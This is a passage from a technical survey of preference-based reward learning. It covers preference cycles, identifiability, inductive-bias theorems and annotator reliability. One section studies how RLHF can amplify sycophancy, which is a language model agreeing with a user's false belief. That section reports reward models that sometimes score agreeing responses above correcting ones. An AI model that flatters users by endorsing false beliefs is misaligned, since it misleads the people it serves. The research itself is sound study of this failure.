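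Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that, at the best fit, each response's predicted share of wins equals its actual share. This rule helps when checking examples by hand.

### A cycle of three responses

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 2/3. This can happen even if every individual is consistent, for example when three equally large groups have the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each preference has log-odds of log 2, so the log-odds around the loop add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. If they were differences between scores, they would add up to zero, so no scores fit.

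If people compare the three pairs equally often, each response wins half of its comparisons, and the best fit gives all three the same score. Now suppose that 80 percent of the comparisons are between A and B, and 10 percent are on each of the other pairs. The wins of C then require its score to lie exactly halfway between the other two. If d is the distance from C to each of them, the wins of A require

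0.8 × ( 2/3 − σ(2d) ) = 0.1 × ( σ(d) − 1/3 ),

which gives d ≈ 0.28. The fit puts A about 0.28 above C, and C about 0.28 above B.

| Preference | Real probability | Predicted, equal sampling | Predicted, 80% A against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 67% | 50% | 64% |
| B over C | 67% | 50% | 43% |
| C over A | 67% | 50% | 43% |

With uneven sampling, the model gets two of the three majorities backwards. If 80 percent of the comparisons were B against C instead, it would rank B first, A second and C last, so the ranking comes entirely from how often each pair is compared.

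A developer could easily miss this, because the fit looks better with uneven sampling: the average divergence is 0.024, compared with 0.057 with equal sampling. On a held-out test set with the same mix of pairs, the fitted model would predict the majority correctly for 80 percent of the comparisons. But a language model trained to maximise the fitted model's score would produce A, even though people choose C over A two times out of three.

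More data makes the fit produce this ranking more often but does not make the ranking more correct. With 100 comparisons split 80, 10 and 10, the fit puts A first, C second and B last about half the time. With 1,000 comparisons it does so about 95 percent of the time, and with 10,000 almost always.

### Margin and connectivity

Even when the Bradley–Terry model is right, a developer needs enough comparisons to estimate the scores. Pukdee and colleagues show that the number needed depends on two properties of the data, which they call margin and connectivity.

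The margin of a pair is the true difference between its scores. A learner orders a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the margin is smaller than the margin, so it can make larger errors on pairs with wide margins and still order them correctly. For instance, if the mean squared error is 0.01, at most 4 percent of pairs can have errors of 0.5 or more. If 90 percent of pairs have margins of at least 0.5, the learner orders at least 86 percent of all pairs correctly.

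Connectivity describes how well the training comparisons pin down the scores that matter later. Consider any two score functions f and g that the network could learn. Connectivity, λ, is the smallest possible value of

(average squared disagreement about score differences on training pairs) / (variance of f − g among test responses).

When λ is close to zero, two reward functions can agree on almost every training comparison and still differ widely on the test responses. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared error in the estimated score differences is at most a constant times

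(1 / λc) × ( complexity of the network + M √( log(2/δ) / n ) ),

where n is the number of comparisons. The numbers c and M depend on the largest allowed score. If the network can't represent the true scores, the bound gains further terms that don't shrink with n.

For a plain table of scores, λ is easy to calculate. In the three-response example, it is 3 with equal sampling and 0.9 with the 80-10-10 split. It would be zero if nobody compared C with anything. With ten responses, comparing all 45 pairs equally often gives a λ of 2.2. Arranging the responses in a chain and comparing only neighbours gives 0.11, because errors accumulate along the chain. For the same number of comparisons, the bound on the squared error is about 20 times larger with the chain.

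Wide margins also make the size of a difference harder to estimate because, as with demonstrators, nearly certain choices reveal little about it. The constant c, the slope of the logistic curve at its flattest relevant point, is 0.105 if scores lie between −1 and 1 but only 0.000045 if they lie between −5 and 5.

Pukdee and colleagues tested both properties with artificial scores. When they spaced the scores evenly without changing their order, a small network ordered more pairs correctly, especially with few comparisons. They then varied how they chose the losing responses, from mostly poor ones to mostly good ones. Connectivity was almost 4 near the middle and below 0.04 at both extremes. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low but not always good when it was high, as we would expect of a worst-case measure.

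They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public data sets. Each model scored responses using features from a fixed language model, and the researchers tested all four on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions:

| Training data | Average learnt margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
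| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP does better than the two safety-focused data sets despite its smaller margins, which fits the theory. But there are only four data sets, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperforms HH-RLHF even though its connectivity is about a quarter as high. The test labels also came from another reward model, so accuracy measures agreement with that model and only indirectly with people.

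### From 128 to 131,072 comparisons

Another of their simulations separates sampling error from the error of a wrong model. The researchers created 16 items with true scores between −1 and 1 and generated comparisons in two ways. In one condition the preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. In the other, the researchers changed the preferences so that no scores could fit them, while keeping the same closest Bradley–Terry model. They then trained the same kind of network on both and measured its error in the scores and in the predicted preference probabilities:

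| Comparisons | Score error, model right | Score error, model wrong | Preference error, model right | Preference error, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 6.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 5.4 points | 9.2 points |
| 32,768 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 2.9 points | 7.2 points |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 2.8 points | 6.6 points |

The score error falls in both conditions and ends up slightly lower when the model is wrong. However, the researchers measured the error against the scores of the closest Bradley–Terry model, so a low error does not guarantee a meaningful ranking. In the cycle example, this error would fall to zero while the ranking stayed arbitrary.

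At 131,072 comparisons, the preference error was more than twice as large when the model was wrong as when it was right. With the wrong model, the error was still falling at that point, so the simulation doesn't show exactly where it would level off, but no amount of data could bring it to zero.

The score error also fell slowly when the model was right. About a thousand times as many comparisons reduced it by a factor of 2.5. In the textbook case, where error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the factor would be about 32.

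### When people overlook the difference

The cycle came from groups with different tastes. Xing shows that scores can also fail to fit when everyone has the same tastes but some differences between responses are easier to notice than others. Suppose a response has a subtle factual error that a careful reader would consider serious. If most raters miss the error, the group chooses that response almost as often as the correct one, and a Bradley–Terry learner gives the two nearly equal scores.

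Xing's model of a comparison is

log-odds = η + β × (difference in deliberate reward).

Deliberate reward is how a person would value a response after taking everything relevant into account. The number β measures how much attention the raters pay to the difference, and η stands for habits such as choosing the first response or the one with the more confident tone. Xing based this formula on an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of gathering information.

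If β is the same for every pair and η is zero, the only effect is to rescale the reward. But when attention varies across pairs, the fitted reward can rank the options wrongly. In one of Xing's examples, the deliberate rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and there are no habits. Raters easily notice why B is better than C, but have difficulty seeing why A is better than either. At one level of attention, they prefer A to B 60 percent of the time, A to C 60 percent of the time, and B to C 88 percent of the time. The majority is right about every pair, yet with equal sampling the best fit ranks B above A, with scores of 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C.

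This happens because the fit matches each response's share of wins. A wins 60 percent of its comparisons, while B wins 40 percent against A and 88 percent against C, an average of 64 percent. B ranks first because it wins so often against C.

Choosing pairs differently would help here. If more than about 42 percent of the comparisons were between A and B, the fit would put A first. But a developer who doesn't already know the right ranking has no obvious reason to compare A and B that often. In the cycle, by contrast, there was no right ranking to recover.

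A more flexible reward model wouldn't solve the problem either, because the choices alone don't determine reward, attention and habits separately. Log-odds of 0.2 could mean a reward difference of 0.2 with full attention (β = 1) or a difference of 2 with a tenth of the attention (β = 0.1). If η can also vary freely, any reward fits the data. Habits may also pass the loop test. If raters add a fixed bonus for a confident tone, the log-odds are still differences between scores, so the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly and learns the bonus as part of the reward.

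When β is known and η is zero, more labels do help. As with demonstrators, the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, which is now β times the reward difference δ. Any method needs at least 3.24/(βδ)² labels to have at most a 5 percent chance of picking the worse response, or 32,400 labels if δ is 1 and β is 0.01. Giving raters more time or better tools to find the difference would raise β, and doubling β cuts the number of labels needed by three quarters.

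To look for violations in real data, Xing used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. About 4.2 percent of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, compared with the 2.5 percent that sampling noise alone would produce on average. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

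No single list of scores fits these votes exactly, but the misfit is small, at about 0.0013 bits per comparison after allowing for noise. Xing doesn't claim that limited attention caused the misfit. Pooling votes from many people and many kinds of prompt can also create cycles. The test can't detect habits that act like a fixed bonus, so a small misfit doesn't show that the scores reflect what people would want on reflection.

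### What the reward model can tell apart

Pooled preferences may contain a cycle that never reaches the reward model. A neural reward model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called a representation, and computes the score from that list, so two responses with the same representation must get the same score.

The model's excess loss is how much worse it predicts choices than someone who knows every preference probability. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides this loss into two parts. One comes from treating different responses as the same, and the other from inconsistencies among the responses the model can distinguish.

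Suppose the representation doesn't distinguish A from C in the cycle with equal sampling. The merged response beats B two thirds of the time when it is really A and one third of the time when it is really C, so it wins half the time on average and the cycle disappears. The excess loss is 0.057 per comparison, all of it from merging. A richer representation that separates A from C removes this source of loss, but the cycle returns. The best fit then gives all three responses the same score, and the excess loss is again 0.057, now entirely from inconsistency.

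Dong and colleagues prove lower bounds on the two parts of the excess loss, which move in opposite directions as the representation becomes richer. In their experiments with synthetic data, ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, the total excess loss was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size. But a richer representation that keeps all the old distinctions can't raise the lowest loss achievable with unrestricted scores, since the scores need not depend on the new detail. An increase in the total must therefore come from limits on the scores, which their theorem assumes, or from imperfect fitting. The result is a good reason to expect more inconsistency in detailed representations, but a weaker reason to prefer coarse ones.

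They also asked whether training the representation and the reward together would find the best balance. They studied a process in which the reward repeatedly shifts the data towards high-scoring responses. Neither part of the loss is certain to fall from one round to the next, and the process settles only when every remaining response has the same score.

### Agreement with a user's mistake

A misfit matters most when it affects behaviour that training amplifies. One example is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that weak optimisation of a learnt reward makes agreement more common on a given prompt if responses that agree with the user have a higher average reward than responses that correct the user. The paper then examines which features of the comparisons produce this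 gap.

The measure of the raters' bias is the log-odds that they prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one, averaged over pairs that contain one of each. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, this average equals the reward gap.

Even then, the share of comparisons that agreeing responses win is a poor guide to their average reward. Suppose all the correcting responses have a reward of 0. Four fifths of the agreeing responses beat them 80 percent of the time, and the remaining fifth win only 0.3 percent of the time. Agreeing responses then win 64 percent of these comparisons, but their average reward is about −0.05, because the very low rewards of that fifth outweigh the modest positive rewards of the rest.

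If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, the bias and the reward gap can have opposite signs. Shapira and colleagues give an example with two agreeing responses, a and b, and two correcting ones, c and d, which make up 10, 50, 30 and 10 percent of the responses. Raters have these preferences:

| | Against c | Against d |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer a | 41.4% | 12.6% |
| Prefer b | 35.6% | 98.0% |

Raters also prefer a to b 49.1 percent of the time and c to d 5.6 percent of the time. The average log-odds favour agreement by 0.316, but the best Bradley–Terry fit gives agreeing responses an average reward 0.066 lower than correcting ones.

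The positive bias comes entirely from the comparison of b with d, where a probability of 98 percent corresponds to log-odds of 3.9. Agreeing responses win only 48 percent of the time, so the learnt reward has the same sign as the win rate minus 50 percent, and the opposite sign to the average log-odds. If we instead call a and b the correcting responses and c and d the agreeing ones, we get the more worrying case, in which the average log-odds favour correction but the learnt reward slightly favours agreement.

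Small misfits can't reverse a strong bias. If all the real and predicted preferences between agreeing and correcting responses lie between 10 and 90 percent, and the predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, the reward gap is at most 0.22 below the bias, so a bias of 0.316 would guarantee a positive gap. This guarantee doesn't cover the example because its preferences are more extreme and its misfit is larger.

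Shapira and colleagues also looked for positive gaps in practice. They used public reward models trained on human comparisons to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of many prompts containing a false belief. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. This may be partly due to their encouraging style, since the researchers produced the two groups with different instructions.

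### Disagreement and anchor questions

An even split between two responses may mean that everyone finds them equally good, or that half the raters love the first and half hate it. Because the noise in the Bradley–Terry model is the same for every response, the model can't represent this difference. Some researchers therefore give each response a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, which describes how much people's opinions of it vary. If the opinions follow normal distributions, the probability that people prefer the first response is

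Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that comparisons don't determine the means and standard deviations. Adding a constant to all the means, or multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number, leaves the preference probabilities and the ranking of the means unchanged. But if raters only compare responses to the same prompt, the multiplier can differ between prompts, so a standard deviation of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another doesn't show which prompt is more divisive. The ambiguity is larger when there are few responses. Three responses give three preference probabilities, but four unknowns remain even after fixing the constant and the multiplier.

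Their solution is to ask two extra questions about each response, whether it is better than a low standard τ₁ and whether it is better than a high standard τ₂. They call these standards anchors. Let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of people who answer yes, and let z₁ and z₂ be the corresponding values of Φ⁻¹(q). Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

For example, if the low standard is 0, the high standard is 1, and 84 percent of people place a response above the low one and 50 percent above the high one, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0. The response's mean and standard deviation are therefore both 1. If the shares for another response are 98 and 50 percent, its mean is also 1 but its standard deviation is about 0.5. People comparing the two responses directly would split evenly, but the anchor questions show that opinions about the first vary twice as much.

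The repair works only if the answers come from the same distribution of opinions as the comparisons. Existing data sets rarely include such answers, so Fang and colleagues generated them from another reward model's scores or from language models' judgements. They set the two standards at fixed positions in the distribution of scores. A reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so its labels contain no direct information about how much people disagree. Any spread that the network learns from these labels must come from differences between responses that the network treats as similar. Asking several people would avoid this problem but cost more.

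The more flexible model can't produce the cycle either. Under it, most people prefer whichever response has the higher mean, so the three majority preferences can never form a cycle.

### When the learner cannot see the state

In the settings discussed so far, the learner sees everything that the raters judge. In a conversation or a robotics task, the reward may depend on something hidden, such as what a user is trying to achieve. The learner then has to infer this from what it observes, and its inferences may be wrong.

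The bus engine illustrates the effect. Suppose the learner knows that keeping a low-mileage engine earns 1 and wants to estimate the reward for keeping a high-mileage one. The true reward is 0.2, but the learner sees mileage only through an unreliable gauge. Given one record, the correct probability of high mileage is 60 percent, so keeping the engine is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52 on average. With enough comparisons against an option worth zero, the learner can measure this 0.52 precisely. But if it wrongly infers an 80 percent chance of high mileage, it solves 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × R = 0.52 for the unknown reward R and gets 0.4, twice the true value.

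Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, derive a general bound for this setting. The reward is a weighted sum of d features, and the learner estimates the weights from N comparisons of histories that last T steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error in the weights is at most

√d / (ρ√N) + T B ε / (ρ√ζ) + r √ζ.

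Here, ε is the average error in the learner's beliefs about the hidden state, B is the largest size of the features, r is the largest allowed size of the weights, and ρ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve for these rewards. The constant ζ is a regularisation term that keeps the analysis valid for combinations of features that the comparisons hardly cover.

The first term is sampling error, which shrinks as N^(−1/2). The second is the bias from wrong beliefs, and the third is the bias from regularisation. More comparisons don't remove either bias. Zolnouri and Cayci choose ζ roughly in proportion to ε, which makes both biases shrink with the square root of the belief error. To halve them, the learner has to reduce its belief error to a quarter of its size. The learner estimates its model of the environment from recordings of how the environment behaves, so more recordings can achieve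 this reduction, but only if the true environment belongs to the class of models the learner considers.

The bound suggests when to stop collecting comparisons. Once N is of the order of 1/ε, the sampling term is about as large as the two biases, and further effort is better spent on improving the learner's beliefs. However, the constants are too large for the bound to give a usable number of comparisons. For example, 1/ρ is about 485 million for a ten-step history in which each step's reward has a magnitude of up to 1.

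Zolnouri and Cayci also assume that, once the learner has the right beliefs, people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If those preferences contain a cycle, the resulting error is in addition to all three terms, and neither more comparisons nor better beliefs will remove it.

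## Theorems on how learners choose among compatible rewards

An algorithm has to return one reward even when many fit the data. In the earlier grid example, R₁ and R₂ lead to identical behaviour on the slippery floor but are exact opposites on the dry one. A learner that favours simple rewards would probably return R₁, which gives +1 for every move to the right, and most people would guess the same. Several theorems show how much this preference can guarantee.

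### Why no rule works for every reward

Skalse and Abate define an inductive bias for a demonstrator model f as a function I that picks one compatible reward for each possible dataset x:

f(I(x)) = x for every x that f can produce.

The rule I may favour short descriptions, small numbers or anything else. As before, g is whatever the engineer computes from the learnt reward, such as the best policy on the dry floor. The rule succeeds for a true reward R\* if g(I(f(R\*))) = g(R\*). Skalse and Abate prove that a rule succeeds for every true reward exactly when g tolerates the ambiguity of f, and in that case every other rule succeeds too.

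To prove this, suppose first that the ambiguity is harmless, meaning that any two rewards with the same data give the same g. The rule returns a reward that fits the data, and the true reward also fits the data, so both give the same g.

Now suppose that some rule succeeds for every true reward, and take two rewards R₁ and R₂ that produce the same data. The rule returns the same reward R in both cases. Because it succeeds whichever of the two is true, g(R) = g(R₁) and g(R) = g(R₂). Therefore g(R₁) = g(R₂), so the ambiguity was already harmless.

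On the dry floor the ambiguity is harmful, because the best policy is to walk right if the reward is R₁ and left if it is R₂. Whatever the rule returns, the resulting policy is wrong for at least one of the two rewards.

A second theorem covers learners whose demonstrator model is wrong. The original definition of robustness required every reward that fits the data to be equivalent to the true one. Skalse and Abate relaxed it to require this only of the reward the rule picks, and found that each model is robust to exactly the same demonstrators under both definitions. This is because both definitions also require the learner to succeed when its model is right. By the first theorem, it can do so only if all rewards compatible with the same data are equivalent, so the rule's choice among them makes no difference. A rule might do better if it only had to succeed on data from a demonstrator that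 differs from the model, but an engineer who believed the model would have no reason to adopt that rule.

### How far a rule can reduce the error

Both theorems treat two rewards as either equivalent or not. If we measure error by STARC distance instead, the choice of rule can make some difference. Let δ be the largest distance between two rewards that fit the same data. The earlier argument about the two floors applies in general, so for any rule, some possible true reward is at least δ/2 from the rule's answer. A rule that picks a reward near the middle of the compatible set can come close to this limit, so a good rule can at best halve the worst-case error.

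For the optimal bus manager, two compatible rewards can be almost 0.79 apart, but the reward in the middle of the arc is within 0.44 of all the others. The 0.44 is slightly more than half of 0.79 because STARC measures distance in a straight line, not along the arc.

A rule can reach the limit of 0.5 on the dry floor by returning a reward of 0 for straight moves, +1.5 for moving right diagonally and −1.5 for moving left diagonally. This reward fits the slippery-floor data perfectly, but it gives 0 for every move on the dry floor, so the engineer cannot use it to choose between policies there. Any reward that distinguishes between policies on the dry floor is 0.71 or more from at least one of R₁ and R₂.

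Suppose the demonstrator model is also wrong, and one of the rewards that fit is at distance ε from the truth. The reward the rule chooses is then at least ε − δ from the truth. For a Boltzmann-rational learner in the training environment, δ is zero, so the rule has no effect on this distance. The learner that mistook a maximum-entropy bus manager for a Boltzmann-rational one ends up 0.12 from the true reward whichever compatible reward it returns.

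Skalse and Abate expect inductive bias to affect their results mainly when δ is small but not zero. In most of the cases they analysed, δ is either zero or very large.

### Betting on a probable reward

An engineer who only needs to be right most of the time has more options. If there is good reason to think that R₁ is true with probability 0.9, a rule that returns R₁ is wrong only 10 percent of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, its regret on the dry floor is 20 when it is wrong, so its average regret is 2. The theorem still holds, because the rule fails whenever R₂ is true.

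The figure of 0.9 cannot come from data on the slippery floor, because those data are equally likely under both rewards and so leave the odds at nine to one, however long the log is. If R₁ is true in only one case out of five, the same rule is wrong 80 percent of the time, and no test on the slippery floor would reveal the problem.

Skalse and Abate describe a general version of this bet. They choose a set of likely rewards that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now a probability, and have the learner return a reward from this set whenever one fits. If the learner always succeeds when the true reward is in the set, it succeeds overall with probability at least 1 − δ. The set might contain all sufficiently simple rewards, or all rewards that are zero almost everywhere. Skalse and Abate leave open which realistic sets meet the condition.

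Assumptions about the true reward help only if the learner is also restricted to rewards that satisfy them. For a change of floor, every reward, however ordinary, is compatible with another reward at the maximum distance from it. Knowing that the true reward is ordinary therefore doesn't stop the learner from returning an extraordinary one. Restricting the learner to a set of rewards doesn't help either if the true reward is outside that set.

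Even when both are in the set, the restriction may be too weak. For example, rewards that depend only on the state and the action cannot differ by redistribution alone, and Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the learner to them may make some errors in the transition probabilities tolerable. But they also note that shaping and redistribution combined still leave one free number per state, and for the engine this is enough to cause trouble:

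| | Keep at low | Replace at low | Keep at high | Replace at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Compatible reward | 451 | −0.5 | −99.8 | −1,000.5 |

When low-mileage engines wear out 50 percent of the time, the two rewards rank all policies identically. On the hillier route, where these engines wear out 51 percent of the time, the best policy under the second reward is to replace low-mileage engines and keep high-mileage ones, which is wrong in both states. A limit on the size of rewards would exclude this example, if the company had grounds for setting one.

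Restricting the set of possible rewards also does little to make a wrong model of the demonstrator acceptable. Skalse and Abate show that even within a restricted set, a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality recovers the whole ranking of policies only if the model's error amounts to a wrong value of β. A learner with the wrong transition probabilities, for instance, recovers the ranking only if, for every reward in the set, the error changes the predicted behaviour exactly as a different β would.

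### Learners that do not fit the data exactly

Many real learners penalise large parameters or stop training early, so they don't fit the data exactly and fall outside this definition of an inductive bias. This doesn't let them avoid harmful ambiguity, because the second half of the proof uses only the fact that the learner gives the same answer to the same data, whether or not that answer fits.

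The first half needs an exact fit, so an inexact learner can fail even when the ambiguity is harmless. Suppose the bus company knows every reward except the replacement cost, which is 0.5 and which unlimited data from a Boltzmann-rational manager would identify. The learner pulls its estimate towards an initial guess of 2, with a penalty that doesn't weaken as the log grows. If the penalty is strong enough, the estimate can end up at 1.5, and the company then never replaces an engine and has a regret of 1.89.

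When the model is wrong, a learner can do better by fitting the data inexactly. For the learner that mistakes a maximum-entropy manager for a Boltzmann-rational one, every reward that fits exactly gives the wrong schedule. A mild prior in favour of replacing worn engines could lead it to a reward that predicts a replacement rate of 51 percent instead of the observed 49, and that reward would give the right schedule. The theorem on wrong models doesn't rule this out, because it covers only rules that fit exactly.

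### When the demonstrator's rationality is unknown too

All these learners start with a model of how rewards produce behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) considered a learner that must also infer this model. They call the model a planner, which can be any function p that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner captures all of a person's skill, bias and confusion. The learner knows the person's policy π perfectly and looks for a planner p and a reward R such that p(R) = π.

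Every reward R passes this test, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. If the person planned optimally, observing them in more environments would narrow down the reward. Here it need not help, because the planner can ignore the reward in those environments too.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the regret can be large by applying a theorem by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. For any policy, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest possible in that environment. In a single choice between two actions with rewards between −1 and 1, for example, the largest possible regret is 2. Someone who knows nothing about the rewards can do no better than flip a coin, which guarantees an expected regret of at most 1.

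A no-free-lunch theorem like this one says little about practice if reasonable learners would reject the strange explanations. The obvious way to reject them is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't work here, and they start from three degenerate explanations that fit any behaviour. For the optimal bus manager's schedule, these are:

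| Planner | Reward | What an assistant that optimised this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Follows this schedule whatever the reward is | 0 everywhere | Anything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for following the schedule, 0 otherwise | Copy the manager |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for following the schedule, 0 otherwise | The opposite of the manager |

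The assistant in the last row replaces low-mileage engines, and its regret is 10.34. If the manager made mistakes, the assistant in the second row would copy them too.

### Why simplicity does not exclude them

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Running the planner from the shortest planner–reward pair that fits the policy on that pair's reward produces the policy. A little more code turns the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs, so each of them is at most slightly longer than the shortest pair.

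Similarly, if a planner p and a reward R explain the behaviour, so do −R and a planner that flips the sign of the reward it is given before applying p. The second pair describes a person who wants the opposite of what we thought and is systematically bad at getting it. The two minus signs add very little to the length of a program, so a learner that prefers simpler programs can barely distinguish a person's reward from its negative.

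A slightly longer explanation can still be much less probable. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so ten extra bits change the odds by a factor of about a thousand. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any pair people would accept as reasonable is much longer than the shortest one. They need this claim to show that simplicity actively favours the degenerate pairs.

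Their evidence for it is qualitative. A reasonable pair has to specify the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about which choices are rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. A reasonable pair therefore contains information about whoever is doing the judging, which the behaviour alone doesn't supply.

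The conjecture could be false. If people's behaviour results from goals and a way of pursuing them, the shortest program for the behaviour may contain both, and a reasonable pair would then be about as short as the degenerate ones. Physicists face a similar problem when they divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions. There is always a degenerate division in which the "law" is a list of everything that happens, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding laws. Even so, if the pairs were nearly equal in length, a few bits would determine which was shortest, and those bits depend on the programming language.

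Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this dependence on the choice of language. One could design a language in which the correct pair is the single character 0 and every other pair is extremely long. Program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as we like. Their results apply to languages in which basic steps, such as negating a reward or running a planner, need only short programs. Most ordinary languages meet this condition, but there is no accepted definition of a reasonable language. Choosing a language because it gives the right answer would require already knowing that answer.

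Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Adding running time doesn't exclude the planner that ignores the reward, which runs as fast as the policy. Penalising only complicated rewards favours the zero reward, while penalising only complicated planners favours the two planners that use only the immediate reward. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which excludes all three degenerate pairs but not a mixture that uses one of them in half the states and another in the rest.

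### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People often agree when they infer what someone else wants. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and argue that a learner needs some too, because it cannot derive them from observation. One such assumption, that people are roughly Boltzmann-rational, has been the starting point for attempts to learn demonstrators' biases from data.

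How a person reaches a decision may also provide information about their reward. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a very strong hand, but Bob is betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have inferred from his manner that his hand is stronger. The two rewards are exact negatives of each other, but they lead to the same action. If we could see that Alice's decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, we would conclude that she wants money. But we would need further assumptions to identify which part of the procedure represents the chance of winning, especially if the procedure is in a human brain.

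### Telling a biased user from an unbiased one

Allowing every conceivable planner makes the problem very hard, but a short list of plausible biases might make it easier. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied a user who repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates. The user learns by Thompson sampling. For each choice, they draw a plausible success rate for each option from their current beliefs and pick the option with the highest draw. The observer sees the choices but not the results.

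In the simplest case, the user sometimes misperceives results, with fixed probabilities. They perceive a success as a success with probability u and a failure as a success with probability v. An option that really succeeds at rate μ then appears to succeed at rate

uμ + v(1 − μ).

Suppose two restaurants serve good meals 80 and 40 percent of the time, with u = 0.9 and v = 0.3. To this user, they appear to do so 78 and 54 percent of the time. An unbiased user with the same initial beliefs, in a town where the true rates are 78 and 54 percent, is as likely as this user to make any given sequence of visits. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices cannot tell the two users apart better than chance. In simulations of up to 800 choices, several classifiers were right 50 percent of the time.

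The ambiguity isn't always harmful. If u is greater than v, as in the example, the bias leaves the order of the restaurants unchanged, and an observer who ignores it still recommends the better one. If u is less than v, the bias reverses the order. An observer who also saw how good the meals were could detect the bias, and in the simulations an observer who saw the results did.

Biechy and colleagues also modelled confirmation bias, in which users become more likely to overlook an option's failures the more they trust it. These users can get stuck on a bad option forever. After 1,000 rounds of one simulation, their regret was 17 times that of unbiased users. It is not known whether an observer can detect this bias from choices alone, but an observer can detect it experimentally by making a trusted option fail repeatedly. A biased user keeps choosing the option after an unbiased user would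 have given up on it.

In simulations, after 16 rounds of forced failures, the user's next choice identified their type about 95 percent of the time. A gentler version, which never dictated the user's choice, took 27 rounds. But the task was easy because the biased user initially noticed only about one failure in 3,600. The proof also requires a strong bias and a user who already trusts the option. The method doesn't work for a fixed misperception with v = 0, because both types of user then recognize every forced failure as a failure. Biechy and colleagues concede that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away. They argue that nobody should fabricate outcomes in practice, and suggest low-stakes tests that use real evidence and have the user's consent.

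### A reward or its reverse

In another recent model, the only ambiguity that matters is between a reward and its negative, and the starting point of training decides between them. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn from several annotators who compare pairs of behaviours. Some annotators are reliable, some answer at random, and some consistently prefer the worse option. The probability that annotator k prefers the first behaviour is

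σ( α_k (R(first) − R(second)) ),

where the trust α_k is positive for reliable annotators, zero for random ones and negative for reversed ones. The learner estimates the reward and all the trust values together.

Changing the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves all the probabilities the same. Hosseini and colleagues prove that if the annotators' comparisons overlap enough, and the learner scales the trust values so that the largest has magnitude 1, then only this sign and a constant added to the reward remain undetermined. The constant is harmless, but the wrong sign makes the learner pursue the worst behaviour it can find.

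Their method starts with a reward of zero everywhere and equal trust in all annotators. At the first step every annotator has the same influence, so the reward moves in the direction that most of the consistent annotators favour. The learner then raises its trust in annotators who agree with this reward and lowers it, eventually below zero, for those who consistently disagree. If training starts from a large random reward instead, the first trust updates favour whichever annotators happen to agree with that reward, and the same feedback then reinforces the accident. Over 200 simulated runs for each group of annotators, the learner found the correct direction this often:

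| Annotators | Large random start | Start at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 62.5% | 0% |

The last two rows illustrate the no-rule theorem. One reliable and three reversed annotators judging by R give the same data as three reliable and one reversed annotator judging by −R. No learner can tell them apart, so its success rates in the two rows can add up to at most 100 percent. A learner that starts at zero has a success rate of 100 percent in the row with a reliable majority and 0 percent in the other. In simulations with ten annotators, this learner found the right direction about 99 percent of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones, and about half the time when they tied.

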